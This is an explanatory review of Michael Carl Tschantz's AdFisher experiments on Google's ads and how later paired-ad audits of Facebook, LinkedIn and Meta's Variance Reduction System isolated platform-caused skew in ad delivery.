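# Michael Carl Tschantz's influence on algorithmic auditing and accountability research

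## AdFisher and its test of cause and effect

Michael Carl Tschantz is a computer scientist who works on privacy, security and discrimination in automated systems. His 2012 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University dealt with rules about the purposes for which an organization may use personal data. His later papers, listed in the computer science bibliography dblp, range from internet censorship and malware detection to definitions of fairness. By 2015 he was at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, California.

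*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), by Tschantz, Amit Datta, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing, set out a way to test whether a website uses a given piece of information about its visitors. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), which Amit Datta wrote as first author with Tschantz and Anupam Datta, presented AdFisher, a program that applied the method to Google's ads.

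Both papers concern what researchers now call a black-box audit, in which an auditor tests a system from outside by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without seeing the code or the data. Online advertising is awkward to audit this way because two parties decide who sees an ad, and a person looking at the page sees only the combined result of their choices. In ad targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see the ad, for instance by naming search terms or an age range. In ad delivery, the platform uses auctions and predictions to choose who among the eligible people does see it. For search ads, as *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) describes, the advertiser gives Google search terms, several versions of the ad and a price per click, and Google holds an auction among the bids whenever somebody searches.

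### Earlier studies of Google's ads

Sweeney's study grew out of searches that included her own name. A search for "Latanya Sweeney" brought up an ad that hinted at an arrest. The ad came from Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records that had no arrest record for her. She then searched for 2,184 names on two websites. First names given mostly to black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, brought up ads suggesting an arrest in 81 to 86 percent of searches on one site and 92 to 95 percent on the other. For names given mostly to white babies, such as Geoffrey and Emma, the word "arrest" appeared in 23 to 29 percent of searches on one site and 0 to 60 percent on the other.

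Two other groups had already studied Google by posing as visitors. Guha, Cheng and Francis (2010), in *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems*, used three browsers. Two behaved identically, to measure how much ads vary between identical visitors, and the third differed in one trait. If the third browser's ads differed by more than that amount, the trait was the likely cause. Wills and Tatar (2012), in *Understanding what they do with what they know*, compared the ads shown after different kinds of browsing with the interests listed on Google's settings page, and found that the ads could change even when the listed interests did not.

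The team thought these findings were important but the reasoning behind them was loose. Three browsers were too few for the test Tschantz and colleagues favored, which by their calculation could never give a p-value below about 0.17 with that sample, however different the ads. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect; researchers usually ask for less than 0.05.) Wills and Tatar worked mostly by hand and did no statistical analysis. Sweeney used the chi-squared test, but it assumes that observations are independent, and she did not report how she allocated names to browsers over a month of searching. If Google's behavior had changed during that month, the change could in principle have been confused with the effect of the names, though Tschantz and colleagues saw no reason to think this had happened. Sweeney also had to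 notice for herself that "arrest" was the word to count.

### Why an outside test cannot be certain

Computer security already had a definition of keeping a secret, which Goguen and Meseguer called noninterference. The definition divides a system's inputs and outputs into high ones, which are sensitive, and low ones, which are everything else. A system has noninterference if any two series of inputs with the same low part always give the same low outputs, even when their high parts differ. On a website, the high input might be a visitor's gender and the low output the ads on a news page. If changing the gender alone can change the ads, the system has interference, meaning that information flows from the gender to the ads. For a system that behaves partly at random, the definition compares the probabilities of the outputs instead.

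Someone with access to a program can check this by reading the code, or by running it twice from the same starting state. An auditor outside Google cannot reset its systems. Tschantz and colleagues proved that this makes certainty impossible, because any black-box method that ever reports a flow of information is unsound, meaning that its report would be wrong on some system. If a method reports a flow after seeing some series of outputs, another system could ignore its inputs and produce the same series. That system has noninterference by construction, but the auditor would see the same record and wrongly report a flow.

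A companion theorem shows that an auditor cannot prove the opposite, that no information flows. For any record that persuades an auditor of this, some other system would have produced the same record but behaved differently on an input the auditor never tried. Both proofs hold even for an auditor who sees every input and output.

That leaves probability, and the team borrowed its approach from experimental science. A pharmacologist cannot both give a drug to a mouse and withhold it from the same mouse, so she splits many mice at random and treats one half. If all the treated mice die and all the others live, she may have happened to treat exactly the mice that were going to die anyway, but that is very unlikely. The tape could produce such a result only through similar bad luck, because its recorded differences would have to line up with the experimenter's random assignment.

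The theorem that justifies this borrowing uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which X has an effect on Y if setting X to a different value, with the other specified factors fixed, changes the probability distribution of Y. Tschantz and colleagues rewrote a system as a set of equations, with a variable for each input and output at each moment. They proved that the system has interference exactly when, for some fixed series of low inputs, the high inputs have an effect on the low outputs. Much of the proof is translation, since both definitions concern what happens to an output when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. But the translation means that researchers can answer a question about secrecy in software with a randomized experiment, which the team called an information flow experiment.

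The theorem requires the low inputs to stay fixed, but Google's low inputs include advertisers' bids, which an outsider can neither see nor control. The team therefore enlarged the system under study to include both Google and its advertisers, which made the bids internal to the system. An effect found this way belongs to the combined system, and Google by itself might still have noninterference.

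### How AdFisher runs an experiment

AdFisher starts by opening Firefox browsers with no history or cookies. Each browser is a simulated user, automated to behave like a person with chosen traits. They all run on the same machine, so location and internet address cannot explain a difference between them. The program then randomly assigns each browser to one of two groups.

In the gender experiment, AdFisher set the gender to female for one group of browsers and to male for the other on Google's Ad Settings, a page where people could see and edit some of what Google had inferred about them. Every browser then visited the 100 most popular employment websites, as ranked by the traffic service Alexa. After all the browsers had finished, they collected ads by repeatedly reloading a page of the Times of India, which carried five Google text ads per page, more than the other news sites the team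 looked at.

The team's equipment could run only ten browsers at once. Comparing browsers run at different times would have added noise, because the supply of ads keeps changing. AdFisher therefore works in blocks of ten, randomly splits each block in half and compares browsers only within the same block. The gender experiment used 100 blocks, or 1,000 browsers.

AdFisher then chooses what to compare, a step that in Sweeney's study had depended on the researcher noticing a pattern. It uses a classifier, a statistical model that learns to predict a browser's group from the ads it received. The model counts how often each combination of title and web address appeared, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results; the sign of the total determines the predicted group. The team trained the classifier on 90% of the browsers and kept the remaining 10% for the test, because a search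 through hundreds of ads will always turn up some that went more to one group by chance. Such chance differences help the classifier on the training data but not on browsers that were not in that data. The researchers can also use the weights to identify which ads distinguished the groups.

The last step is to decide whether the classifier's accuracy on the remaining browsers could be due to chance. Most textbook tests assume that the observations are independent. Datta and colleagues avoided that assumption because all the browsers draw on the same pool of ads and the same advertisers' budgets, and they had evidence from the earlier paper that the browsers affect one another. In one experiment in that paper, the team collected ads in ten rounds, using a fresh browser each time, and ran seven other browsers alongside it in five rounds chosen at random. The browsers that ran alone received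 37 different ads over their five rounds, compared with 25 for those that ran alongside others. Three repetitions gave the same pattern. Another test followed two browsers through 200 reloads of a Chicago Tribune page, and each seemed to get one kind of ad for a while before switching to another.

Ignoring this can produce many false alarms. Tschantz and colleagues compared groups of browsers that had received no treatment, so any significant difference had to be a false alarm. The chi-squared test, applied to individual ads, produced 12 false alarms, while each method that treated a whole browser as one observation produced one.

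The permutation test, which AdFisher uses, needs no independence. It relies on the random assignment alone. If the treatment did nothing, the labels "male" and "female" are arbitrary, and the results would have been the same under any other assignment. The test therefore reshuffles the labels and counts how often chance gives a difference as large as the one observed:

p = (1/|A|) × Σ I[s(y) ≤ s(a(y))]

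Here y is the list of results in order of group, s measures the difference between the groups, A is the set of permitted reshufflings, and |A| is its size. The sum runs over every reshuffling a in A. The term I[…] equals 1 when the reshuffled data give a difference at least as large as the real data, and 0 otherwise. The p-value is thus the share of permitted reshufflings that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

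Suppose researchers simulate eight users, four in each group, and predict that the male group will see more of some ad. The four "male" browsers see it 9, 7, 6 and 3 times, and the four "female" ones 2, 1, 1 and 0 times. There are 70 ways to split the eight users into labeled groups of four. Only the actual split puts the four highest counts in the male group, so p = 1/70, or about 0.014. If the 3 and the 2 were swapped, two of the 70 splits would give a difference at least as large, and p would be 2/70, or about 0.029. With six users, three in each group, there are only 20 splits, so p cannot be lower than 0.05.

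AdFisher measures difference by counting the test browsers that the classifier assigns to the right group, and it reshuffles labels only within blocks. Each block of ten browsers can be split evenly in 252 ways, so the ten test blocks of the gender experiment allow 252^10, or about 10^24, reshufflings, too many for any computer to go through. AdFisher instead draws a million at random and reports a cautious upper bound on the p-value, which is 0.0000053 when none of the million matches the real result.

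### What the experiments found

Datta and colleagues ran 21 experiments in which 17,370 simulated users collected over 600,000 ads. The simulated users never clicked on an ad, and the team estimated the total cost to advertisers at about $400.

The gender experiment in May 2014 produced the result that drew the most attention. The classifier picked the right group for 93% of the test browsers. The two ads that most strongly indicated the male group were for a career-coaching service, with titles such as "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only". Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group, while each group received about 21,700 ads in all. According to the team's project page, Carnegie Mellon's *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*, 402 of the 500 "male" browsers saw the more frequent ad at least once, compared with 60 of the 500 "female" ones,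 so the gap did not come from a few browsers receiving the ads repeatedly.

This was one of five experiments on gender, and the only one with a significant result.

| Sites visited first | Source of ads | Month in 2014 | Classifier accuracy | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Times of India | May | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| Employment | The Guardian | July | 57% | 0.12 |
| Employment and the ten most popular US sites | Times of India | July | 56% | 0.14 |
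| Employment | Times of India | July | 55% | 0.20 |
| None | Times of India | May | 48% | 0.77 |

Running five experiments makes a chance finding more likely, so the team multiplied the smallest p-value by five. The May result remains clearly significant after this correction and is very unlikely to be a fluke of random assignment, but it depended on a single advertiser's campaign. When the team repeated the set-up in July, the two coaching ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170, and one of them did not appear at all. All 48 appearances were in the male group, which fits the earlier pattern, but they were too few to establish anything.

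The method can detect an effect but cannot rule one out, so the four inconclusive experiments do not show that Google ignored the gender setting in those cases. A real effect may be too small for the sample, or may show up in ads that nobody collected. Google might also have noticed ten browsers at one internet address and stopped varying their ads.

Likewise, a positive result shows only that the setting changed the ads for these browsers at that time. It gives little indication of how often real people encounter the same effect, since few job seekers visit 100 employment sites in a row. The team could also choose sites where effects were easiest to see. In the earlier work, it had tried Fox News, found no effect and moved on to the Times of India. Choosing sites this way is legitimate for proving that an effect exists, but it would be a serious fault in a study of how common the effect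 is. Such a study would have required a random sample of users, with their browsers and habits, which the team considered too expensive.

The experiment varied a gender setting, not a person's gender. Men and women may differ in what they search for and click on, and Google can respond to those differences regardless of the setting. The simulated users had no such differences, so the experiment isolated the effect of the setting but left out much of what gender means in practice. The test also treated Google and its advertisers as one system, so it could not show which of them had caused the gap.

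The experiments on sensitive topics gave a more robust result. One group of 500 browsers visited the 100 most popular websites on substance abuse while another 500 did nothing, and then both groups collected ads. The first group received ads for Watershed, a drug and alcohol rehabilitation center, 3,309 times according to the paper's text (the rows of its table add up to 3,409), and the second group received none. Yet the Ad Settings page was still empty for every browser that had visited the sites, so a user who checked it would have found no sign that those visits affected the ads. Three variations, with other sites or on another date, also gave significant results.

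The team suspected remarketing, in which an advertiser's ads follow people who have visited its website, because Watershed's own site was among the 100. The design could not confirm this or separate an interest in substance abuse from anything else the visited pages had in common. Websites about disability produced a similar effect, with 1,076 ads for mobility equipment in one group and none in the other. In that test the settings page did change, but none of the interests it listed was directly connected with disability. Tests with sites on infertility, mental disorders and adult content found no significant difference. Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, found evidence that Google may filter sensitive interests out of the page, which is another possible reason for their absence.

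Ad Settings did give people some control. After visiting car websites, browsers that opted out of tracking received different ads from browsers that did not opt out. When one group deleted an interest in dating that Google had inferred, it received 34 ads with words such as "romance" or "relationship", while the group that kept the interest received 109. After correction for the other tests, the p-value was 0.0456, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The same test with an interest in weight loss was inconclusive.

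Experiments of this kind later became harder to repeat. Carnegie Mellon reported that Google began requiring people to sign in to view or edit their demographics and inferred interests on the page, and AdFisher had relied on fresh browsers that could do so anonymously.

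## How later ad audits isolated the platform's part

AdFisher's gender experiment did not establish whether the difference in ads came from the coaching company that bought them, rival advertisers bidding for the same visitors, or Google. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) wrote that neither Sweeney's method nor AdFisher's could isolate the effect of the platform's algorithm from the effects of competition among advertisers and user activity.

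Later researchers closed much of the gap by buying the ads themselves. Auditors who are also the advertiser choose the targeting, so they can keep it fixed while they change the ad or the budget. They also don't need simulated users, since the platform reports how many real people saw the ad and breaks the total down by gender, age or place. But they see only totals, and they give up the random assignment that AdFisher relied on, because they are studying how the platform itself decides who sees each ad.

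### A science-career ad that reached more men

Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad promoting careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries. They asked Facebook to show it to both men and women and varied only the country. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women, with the widest gap among people in their prime career years. Women's lack of interest was a poor explanation for the difference. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it on almost all the platforms studied, which also included Instagram, Twitter and Google.

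Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the gap to price. Many advertisers want to reach younger women, which makes them more expensive to reach, so a system that seeks the cheapest views will buy more views by men. They called this crowding out. Nasr and Tschantz (2019) recount in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* that Google had suggested something similar about AdFisher's coaching ads. Google's suggestion was that the coaching company may have sought men and women equally but lost the auctions for women to advertisers of other products.

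The economists Lambrecht and Tucker studied only one ad, so they could not tell whether Facebook had also predicted that it would suit men better. To motivate their study, they presented the AdFisher paper and Sweeney's as evidence of a pattern that still needed an explanation. *Algorithmic Bias?* does not cite *Discrimination in Online Personalization*, the 2018 legal analysis that Tschantz and the two Dattas wrote with Jael Makagon and Deirdre Mulligan.

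### Separating price from prediction

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran the same Facebook ad to the same audience with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. If women cost more to reach, an advertiser with a small budget should lose more of the auctions for them. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. The correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ads were open to all US adults, and −0.73 when the team used lists of random phone numbers instead. The market alone can therefore produce skew, which is a difference between an ad's actual audience and the baseline audience.

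For the remaining experiments, the team gave every ad the same budget and target audience and ran the ads at the same time. Competing bids and the mix of people online then affected all the ads alike, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook treated the ads. The people who saw a bodybuilding ad were over 75% men, and those who saw a cosmetics ad were over 90% women.

Ali and colleagues then tested which part of the two ads caused the gap between their audiences. When the ads had a blank picture and no text, and differed only in the website they linked to, their audiences were 48% and 40% men. Adding the headline and text changed little, but adding the picture brought back the large gap. When the team swapped the pictures on two ads that had been running for six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at much the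 same rates as before.

This suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures by machine, without waiting to see who clicked. To check, the team took five pictures with a stereotypical appeal to men and five with a stereotypical appeal to women, and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square but the file still held the image. Among all US users, the nearly invisible "masculine" pictures reached audiences of about 60% men and the "feminine" ones about 45% men, close to the results for the visible versions. Because users could not see the difference between the pictures, their reactions to them could not have caused the gap. Data on clicks could not have ruled this out as cleanly. The team did not learn how the classifier works.

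The same thing happened with realistic job ads. The team advertised eleven kinds of work, with five pictures for each, and linked every ad to real vacancies. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, supermarket cashier ads one that was 85% female, and taxi ads one that was 75% Black. The Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to over 72% across the housing ads.

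Facebook does not report viewers' race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. From North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race, they uploaded a list of white voters from some media markets, such as Raleigh–Durham, and Black voters from others, such as Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook reported a view in Charlotte, the viewer was probably Black. About 10% of views fell outside the chosen markets, and the team could not assign a race to those viewers.

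With this method, a regional preference can look like a racial one. Ali and colleagues addressed this in the housing test by running each ad again with the regions reversed. They used only one arrangement for the job ads, so the racial figures for those ads are less reliable than the gender figures, which Facebook reports itself. They also warned that their results describe their own ads, not all ads for lumberjacks. Similarly, AdFisher could show that an effect existed but not how common it was.

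Ali and colleagues cite both of the team's papers. They cite AdFisher as a study of discrimination in Google's advertising and as one of several works suggesting that a platform itself could introduce discrimination. They cite the legal analysis on how discrimination can enter the targeting and delivery of job ads and who might be liable.

### Pairing jobs that need the same qualifications

A platform could respond to the lumber result by arguing that more of the men in the audience may have been qualified for the work. US employment law allows some preferences based on genuine job requirements, so this argument could matter in court. To answer it, Imana and colleagues used a stricter form of paired-ad audit in their 2021 job-ad study. In a paired-ad audit, researchers buy two ads that differ in one respect, run them together and compare the audiences. Imana and colleagues chose pairs of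 employers that offered similar jobs but had very different workforces.

Delivery drivers for Domino's and Instacart need much the same skills, yet 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. For software engineers, the team paired Nvidia with Netflix, which had a larger share of women in technical jobs. For sales staff, they paired a car dealership with a jeweler, since women held 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers and 62% at jewelry stores. An algorithm that considered only qualifications should show the two ads in each pair to similar mixes of men and women, but one that had learned from the existing workforces might not.

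The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with neutral pictures and text. All nine Facebook runs showed significant skew. Eight of the nine LinkedIn runs did not, and the ninth was barely significant, in the opposite direction from what the researchers said they had expected. With nine tests at the 5% level, one false positive would not be surprising.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it may appear. LinkedIn did not break down viewers by gender, so the researchers inferred gender from counties, and LinkedIn hid the counties with very few viewers. In one run of the driver ads, this left 474 identifiable people for Domino's, 49% of them women, and 426 for Instacart, 54% of them women. The gap is in the predicted direction, but with so few people it would have had to be about 6.5 percentage points to be significant. The audit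 can rule out a skew on LinkedIn as large as the one Ali and colleagues found for lumber ads, but not a small one.

The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to apply, so Facebook could say that it was only following instructions. They therefore repeated the Facebook test, this time asking it to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each kind of job still showed significant skew. This suggests that the advertiser's goal can increase the skew but is not its only cause.

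Imana and colleagues cite AdFisher for its earlier finding and for the unsolved problem of what caused it. They also cite the legal analysis, which shaped the design of their audit because it set out which sources of skew might make a platform liable.

### The same design for college ads

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the design to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. They paired for-profit colleges, which enroll a larger share of Black students, with public universities that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were.

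The ads showed a campus or a logo and used the same headline apart from the college's name. The researchers ran each of three pairs twice, reversing the link between region and race the second time. In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black users than the other ad's audience, and in five the difference was significant. If both audiences had been 60% Black, the researchers would have counted no skew, since more Black users might have been online.

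The differences grew when the ads used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which included students' faces. In one comparison for the Strayer pair, the gap rose from 7 percentage points to 11. The researchers also tested ads for three universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. All three ads reached a larger share of Black users than the paired public university's ad, and the difference was significant for two of them.

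Colleges are harder to match than delivery jobs. The researchers acknowledge that people may differ in how familiar they are with a college or in their ties to its alumni, and a platform could respond to those differences. They cite the 2018 legal analysis for the doctrine under which discrimination is judged by outcomes, whatever the cause. They do not cite the AdFisher paper.

The designs differ mainly in how many rival explanations they remove:

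| Audit | What differed | What stayed the same | What could still explain a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdFisher | Gender setting | Browsing, location and time | Advertisers' targeting, rival bids or the platform |
| Lambrecht and Tucker | Country | Ad and gender-neutral targeting | Rival bids or the platform's predictions |
| Ali and colleagues, job ads | Type of job and picture | Audience, budget and time | Predictions, including ones about qualifications |
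| Imana and colleagues, job ads | Employer | Audience, budget, time and required skills | Predicted interest in the employer |
| Imana and colleagues, college ads | College | Audience, budget, time and type of degree | Predicted interest in, or familiarity with, the college |

### Do the tests need independent users?

The AdFisher team had avoided tests that assume independent observations. The paired-ad audits returned to them. Ali and colleagues compared the shares of men in two audiences with this statistic:

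Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is the share in both audiences combined. The researchers required a Z of at least 2.576, the threshold for the 99% level. They also checked that the 99% confidence intervals did not overlap and corrected for the 55 possible comparisons among eleven jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann used the same statistic at the 95% level.

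The formula assumes that each person reached is an independent draw, and the team's objection to that assumption applies here. One person may see both ads. A platform may also learn from the first clicks and steer the rest of the campaign accordingly, so that a few chance responses affect thousands of later views. In the job-ad study, Imana and colleagues conceded that only the platform could verify independence. In the education study, they used a large audience to make overlap less likely, but this doesn't address the platform's learning.

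If such dependence doubled the true standard error, every Z would fall by half. The Facebook sales ads had Z values of 11 or more, so even after halving they would be at least 5.5, still far above the threshold. The one significant LinkedIn result, at about 2.15, would no longer be significant.

A more cautious test would count each run as a single observation. If Meta, Facebook's owner, had ignored the difference between the two colleges in a pair, either ad would have been equally likely to reach the larger share of Black users, and the chance of all six runs going in the predicted direction would have been 1/2⁶, or about 0.016. The overall finding about college ads therefore holds without assuming that users are independent. Claims about a single pair still need that assumption, because two or three runs are too few. Even three out of three would happen by chance with probability 1/8,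 or 0.125.

### Testing a remedy

Tschantz also worked on preventing skew. He and Nasr designed bidding strategies for advertisers that want to reach men and women equally. Under the strictest strategy, the number of men who have seen the ad may never differ from the number of women by more than one.

Suppose an advertiser values any viewer at 20, while rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men, and ad slots for a woman and then two men come up for auction. Without the rule, the advertiser would not win the woman's slot. Under the rule, it should bid 22 for her slot and pay 21, a loss of 1, because winning that slot lets it also win the second man's, for a gain of 15. In simulations, the cost to advertisers was manageable under the more realistic settings, and the auctioneer's revenue stayed about the same or rose.

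Meta's remedy also adjusts bids, but the platform does the adjusting. In 2022 the company settled a case in which the US Justice Department had accused it of discriminatory housing advertising. It agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, and later extended the system voluntarily to ads for jobs and credit. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. While an ad is running, the system compares each group's share of the ad's views with a baseline, the group's share of all ad views in the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. It then raises or lowers the bids made for the advertiser to bring the two closer. The measure of the remaining gap is

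V = ½ × Σ |E − D|

where E is a group's baseline share, D is its share of this ad's views, and the sum runs over the groups. Despite the name, this is not the variance of statistics textbooks. If the baseline is half men and half women but the ad's views are 40% by men and 60% by women, V = ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The system would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires V to be no higher than 0.1 for gender in 91.7% of ads and for race in 81%.

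Because the measure counts views rather than people, it can miss large inequalities. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score a perfect zero against an even baseline. The targets also give a small ad the same weight as a large one. Using data on nearly 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of all views. They showed that the terms would permit this but did not show that Meta does it.

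The researchers tested the system itself by running the same ad twice and declaring only one copy as a housing ad, which switched the system on for that copy. They used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and insurance, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads. They also sent the copies to separate audiences so they would not bid against each other. Earlier paired-ad audits could guarantee that both ads faced the same competition, but this one could not, so the researchers repeated each comparison on three random audiences, for 36 pairs in all.

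The system did what the settlement required. V for race exceeded 0.1 in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it fell below 0.1 in all 18 and below 0.05 in 15. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads with the system on. This is somewhat circular, since those ads will lie close to their own average. However, a separate estimate, based on how many people in each group Meta had matched to accounts, was almost the same, which makes the circularity much less worrying.

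But on average the ads reached 9.82% fewer people with the system on, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, the gap between the two groups narrowed even though both saw the ad less. The voluntary extension to job and credit ads also appeared weaker. The hair-product ad's audience was 60 to 65% Black without the system, 43 to 44% when the ad was declared as housing, and 55 to 60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad.

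The researchers then divided the same $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did. The extra cost therefore came from how Meta met the settlement, not from balancing delivery itself. In this paper, Imana and colleagues cite AdFisher as earlier evidence of discrimination in ad delivery, and Nasr and Tschantz for the alternative of changing advertisers' bids. They do not cite the 2018 legal analysis.

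Splitting a budget works only if the advertiser can target each group. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google and wanted its audience to be half men and half women. Google had shown the agency's ads more to users it labeled male. The agency could target users labeled male or female, but not users whose gender Google had failed to infer, so a simple split would have left them out. Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that included them, which reduced the skew and cost less than targeting every group directly.

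In that paper, published in June 2026, Corpus and Koenecke report that Meta's system is still running and covers housing, job and credit ads, and any other ad an advertiser chooses to label that way. They date its launch to 2024, but the 2024 education study gives 2023 as the start for housing ads. The system applies only on Meta's own platforms, and advertisers still cannot set the balance they want.

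## Citations in audit research and audits of recommender systems

The studies of ad delivery mostly cite AdFisher for an early finding whose cause was still unexplained. Researchers in other areas cite it for other purposes, and some say it showed more than the experiment established.

In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) compare audits of algorithms with an older social science method, in which researchers send matched testers or résumés to landlords and employers to detect discrimination. They list the AdFisher paper among audits that check whether a system works as promised, with no particular focus on discrimination. They also cite it, along with Sweeney's study, as one of the few audits to look for and find disparate treatment, the legal term for decisions that take a protected trait such as gender into account. Both uses have a basis in the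 paper, which tested Google's settings page as well as the effect of gender. But disparate treatment is committed by a particular decision maker, and AdFisher tested Google and its advertisers together.

Vecchione and colleagues also discuss an objection to experiments that change only a marker of gender or race. The objection is that what it means to be a woman does not depend on which box someone ticks on a form. It applies closely to AdFisher, because the experimental treatment was a choice on a settings page.

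In *More and Scammier Ads*, Mai, Coelho and colleagues (2025) tested how turning off personalization changes the ads a user sees on YouTube. Simulated users with three different privacy settings watched the same 400 videos in parallel from the same location. This design is much like that of AdFisher's gender experiment, though a citation may not show such a close resemblance. Across 450 such sequences in five countries, turning personalization off led to about 1.3 times as many ads, and scams and other predatory ads rose from 2.5% of the total to 8.7%.

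Mai and colleagues cite AdFisher directly, but in a list of nine works supporting the statement that a platform's delivery system can produce a different audience from the one the advertiser intended. AdFisher could not show this, but Ali and colleagues, also on the list, did.

The team also released AdFisher as free software. A researcher testing another platform would have to write new code for its actions and measurements, but could reuse the code that randomly assigns treatments and analyzes the data. Researchers later used AdFisher to test how well popular privacy tools work against newer tracking techniques such as fingerprinting, which recognizes a browser by its configuration. They chose its method partly because it can detect effects that nobody anticipated. Mai and colleagues wrote their own program instead of using AdFisher.

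A citation count would give equal weight to a paper that reran the software and one that mentioned the gender result in a footnote. It would also leave out most readers outside universities. Carnegie Mellon's project page lists coverage in the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, and mentions by the American Civil Liberties Union and in a White House report.

### How the gender finding changes in retelling

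The experiment measured how often browsers with different gender settings received ads for a coaching service. Legal writers who use it as evidence of discrimination do not always describe what it measured in this way.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* at first follows the original study closely, reporting that Google showed the coaching agency's ads to "simulated males" more often than to simulated females. It also quotes the team's statement that the cause was unknown. But the sentence before that quotation refers to "women" who were shown fewer ads for high-paying jobs, although no women took part and the ads were for coaching.

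*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* departs further from the experiment when it describes women being shown "ads for lower paying jobs". The experiment did not compare the pay of the jobs advertised to each group, and the lists of ads that Datta and colleagues published do not support the claim. The two ads that most strongly identified the "female" browsers came from a general job-listing site and a Toyota dealer. An ad for jobs at Goodwill, a charity that runs thrift stores, did appear more often in the female group, 121 times against 39. But the five ads that best identified the male group included one for truck-driving jobs and one for becoming a youth counselor, which appeared 310 times in the male group and never in the female group.

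The same article reports speculation that Google's system had learned from women who clicked on ads for lower-paid work, then states this as fact in the next sentence. This explanation is possible, but the experiment provided no evidence either way, because its simulated users never clicked and the team could not see anyone else's clicks.

Press coverage may have contributed to the change in wording. The article cites a Guardian report with the headline "Women Less Likely to be Shown Ads for High-Paid Jobs on Google". The team's own abstract was only slightly more precise. It correctly attributes the difference to the gender setting, but describes the ad as "related to high paying jobs" and does not mention coaching. This would matter in a legal dispute, because the loose wording suggests that employers hid jobs from women, when the result concerns one coaching company's campaign.

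### Parallel work on auditing

Other researchers were developing audits at the same time. In 2014, the year in which Tschantz and colleagues published their methodology, Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton, Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort classified the ways of auditing an online platform. Their list, as Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, summarize it for a university course, has five designs:

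- A code audit inspects the algorithm itself.
- A noninvasive user audit collects information from volunteers about what they did and saw on the platform.
- A scraping audit sends the platform repeated automated queries.
- A sock puppet audit uses programs that impersonate users.
- A crowdsourced audit recruits people to act as the testers.

AdFisher's browsers are sock puppets in the classification by Sandvig and his co-authors, who adapted the discrimination audits of social science. Tschantz and colleagues started instead from the computer-security problem of tracing information through a system. The classification helps a researcher choose who or what will act as the user, and Tschantz and colleagues' methodology then covers how to assign treatments and decide whether a difference is due to chance.

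Sandvig and Karahalios later helped run a sock puppet audit of housing websites, *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020). The researchers built browsing profiles associated with particular races and genders. The number and type of housing ads varied with the profile's race, and the recommendations on property sites varied with its gender.

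At Columbia University, Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues built XRay, which compares accounts that hold overlapping but not identical data. If an ad appears mainly in the accounts containing a certain email, the email probably triggered it. Datta and colleagues pointed out that XRay can check many possible inputs against a single ad but looks for correlations and does not test for causation. AdFisher tests one input at a time and searches all the ads for a difference. The Columbia group's next tool, Sunlight (2015), tested its hypotheses on separate data and corrected for their large number, which gave the two teams similar protections against chance findings.

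The course slides by Head and Metaxa trace the history of AI auditing from the field experiments of the 1940s through Sweeney's study to Sandvig's classification. AdFisher does not appear in that history or in the references. The course's teachers could evidently explain how AI auditing developed without the team's work, though one course is weak evidence about a whole field.

### Audits of recommender systems

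A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. To audit one with simulated users, researchers create groups of accounts, have them watch chosen content, record what the platform then recommends, and compare the groups. This is simpler than auditing ads in one respect, because an auditor who finds a difference does not have to consider whether a rival bidder caused it. Mai and colleagues note that Google alone decides which videos YouTube recommends, whereas ads also depend on advertisers' budgets and targeting.

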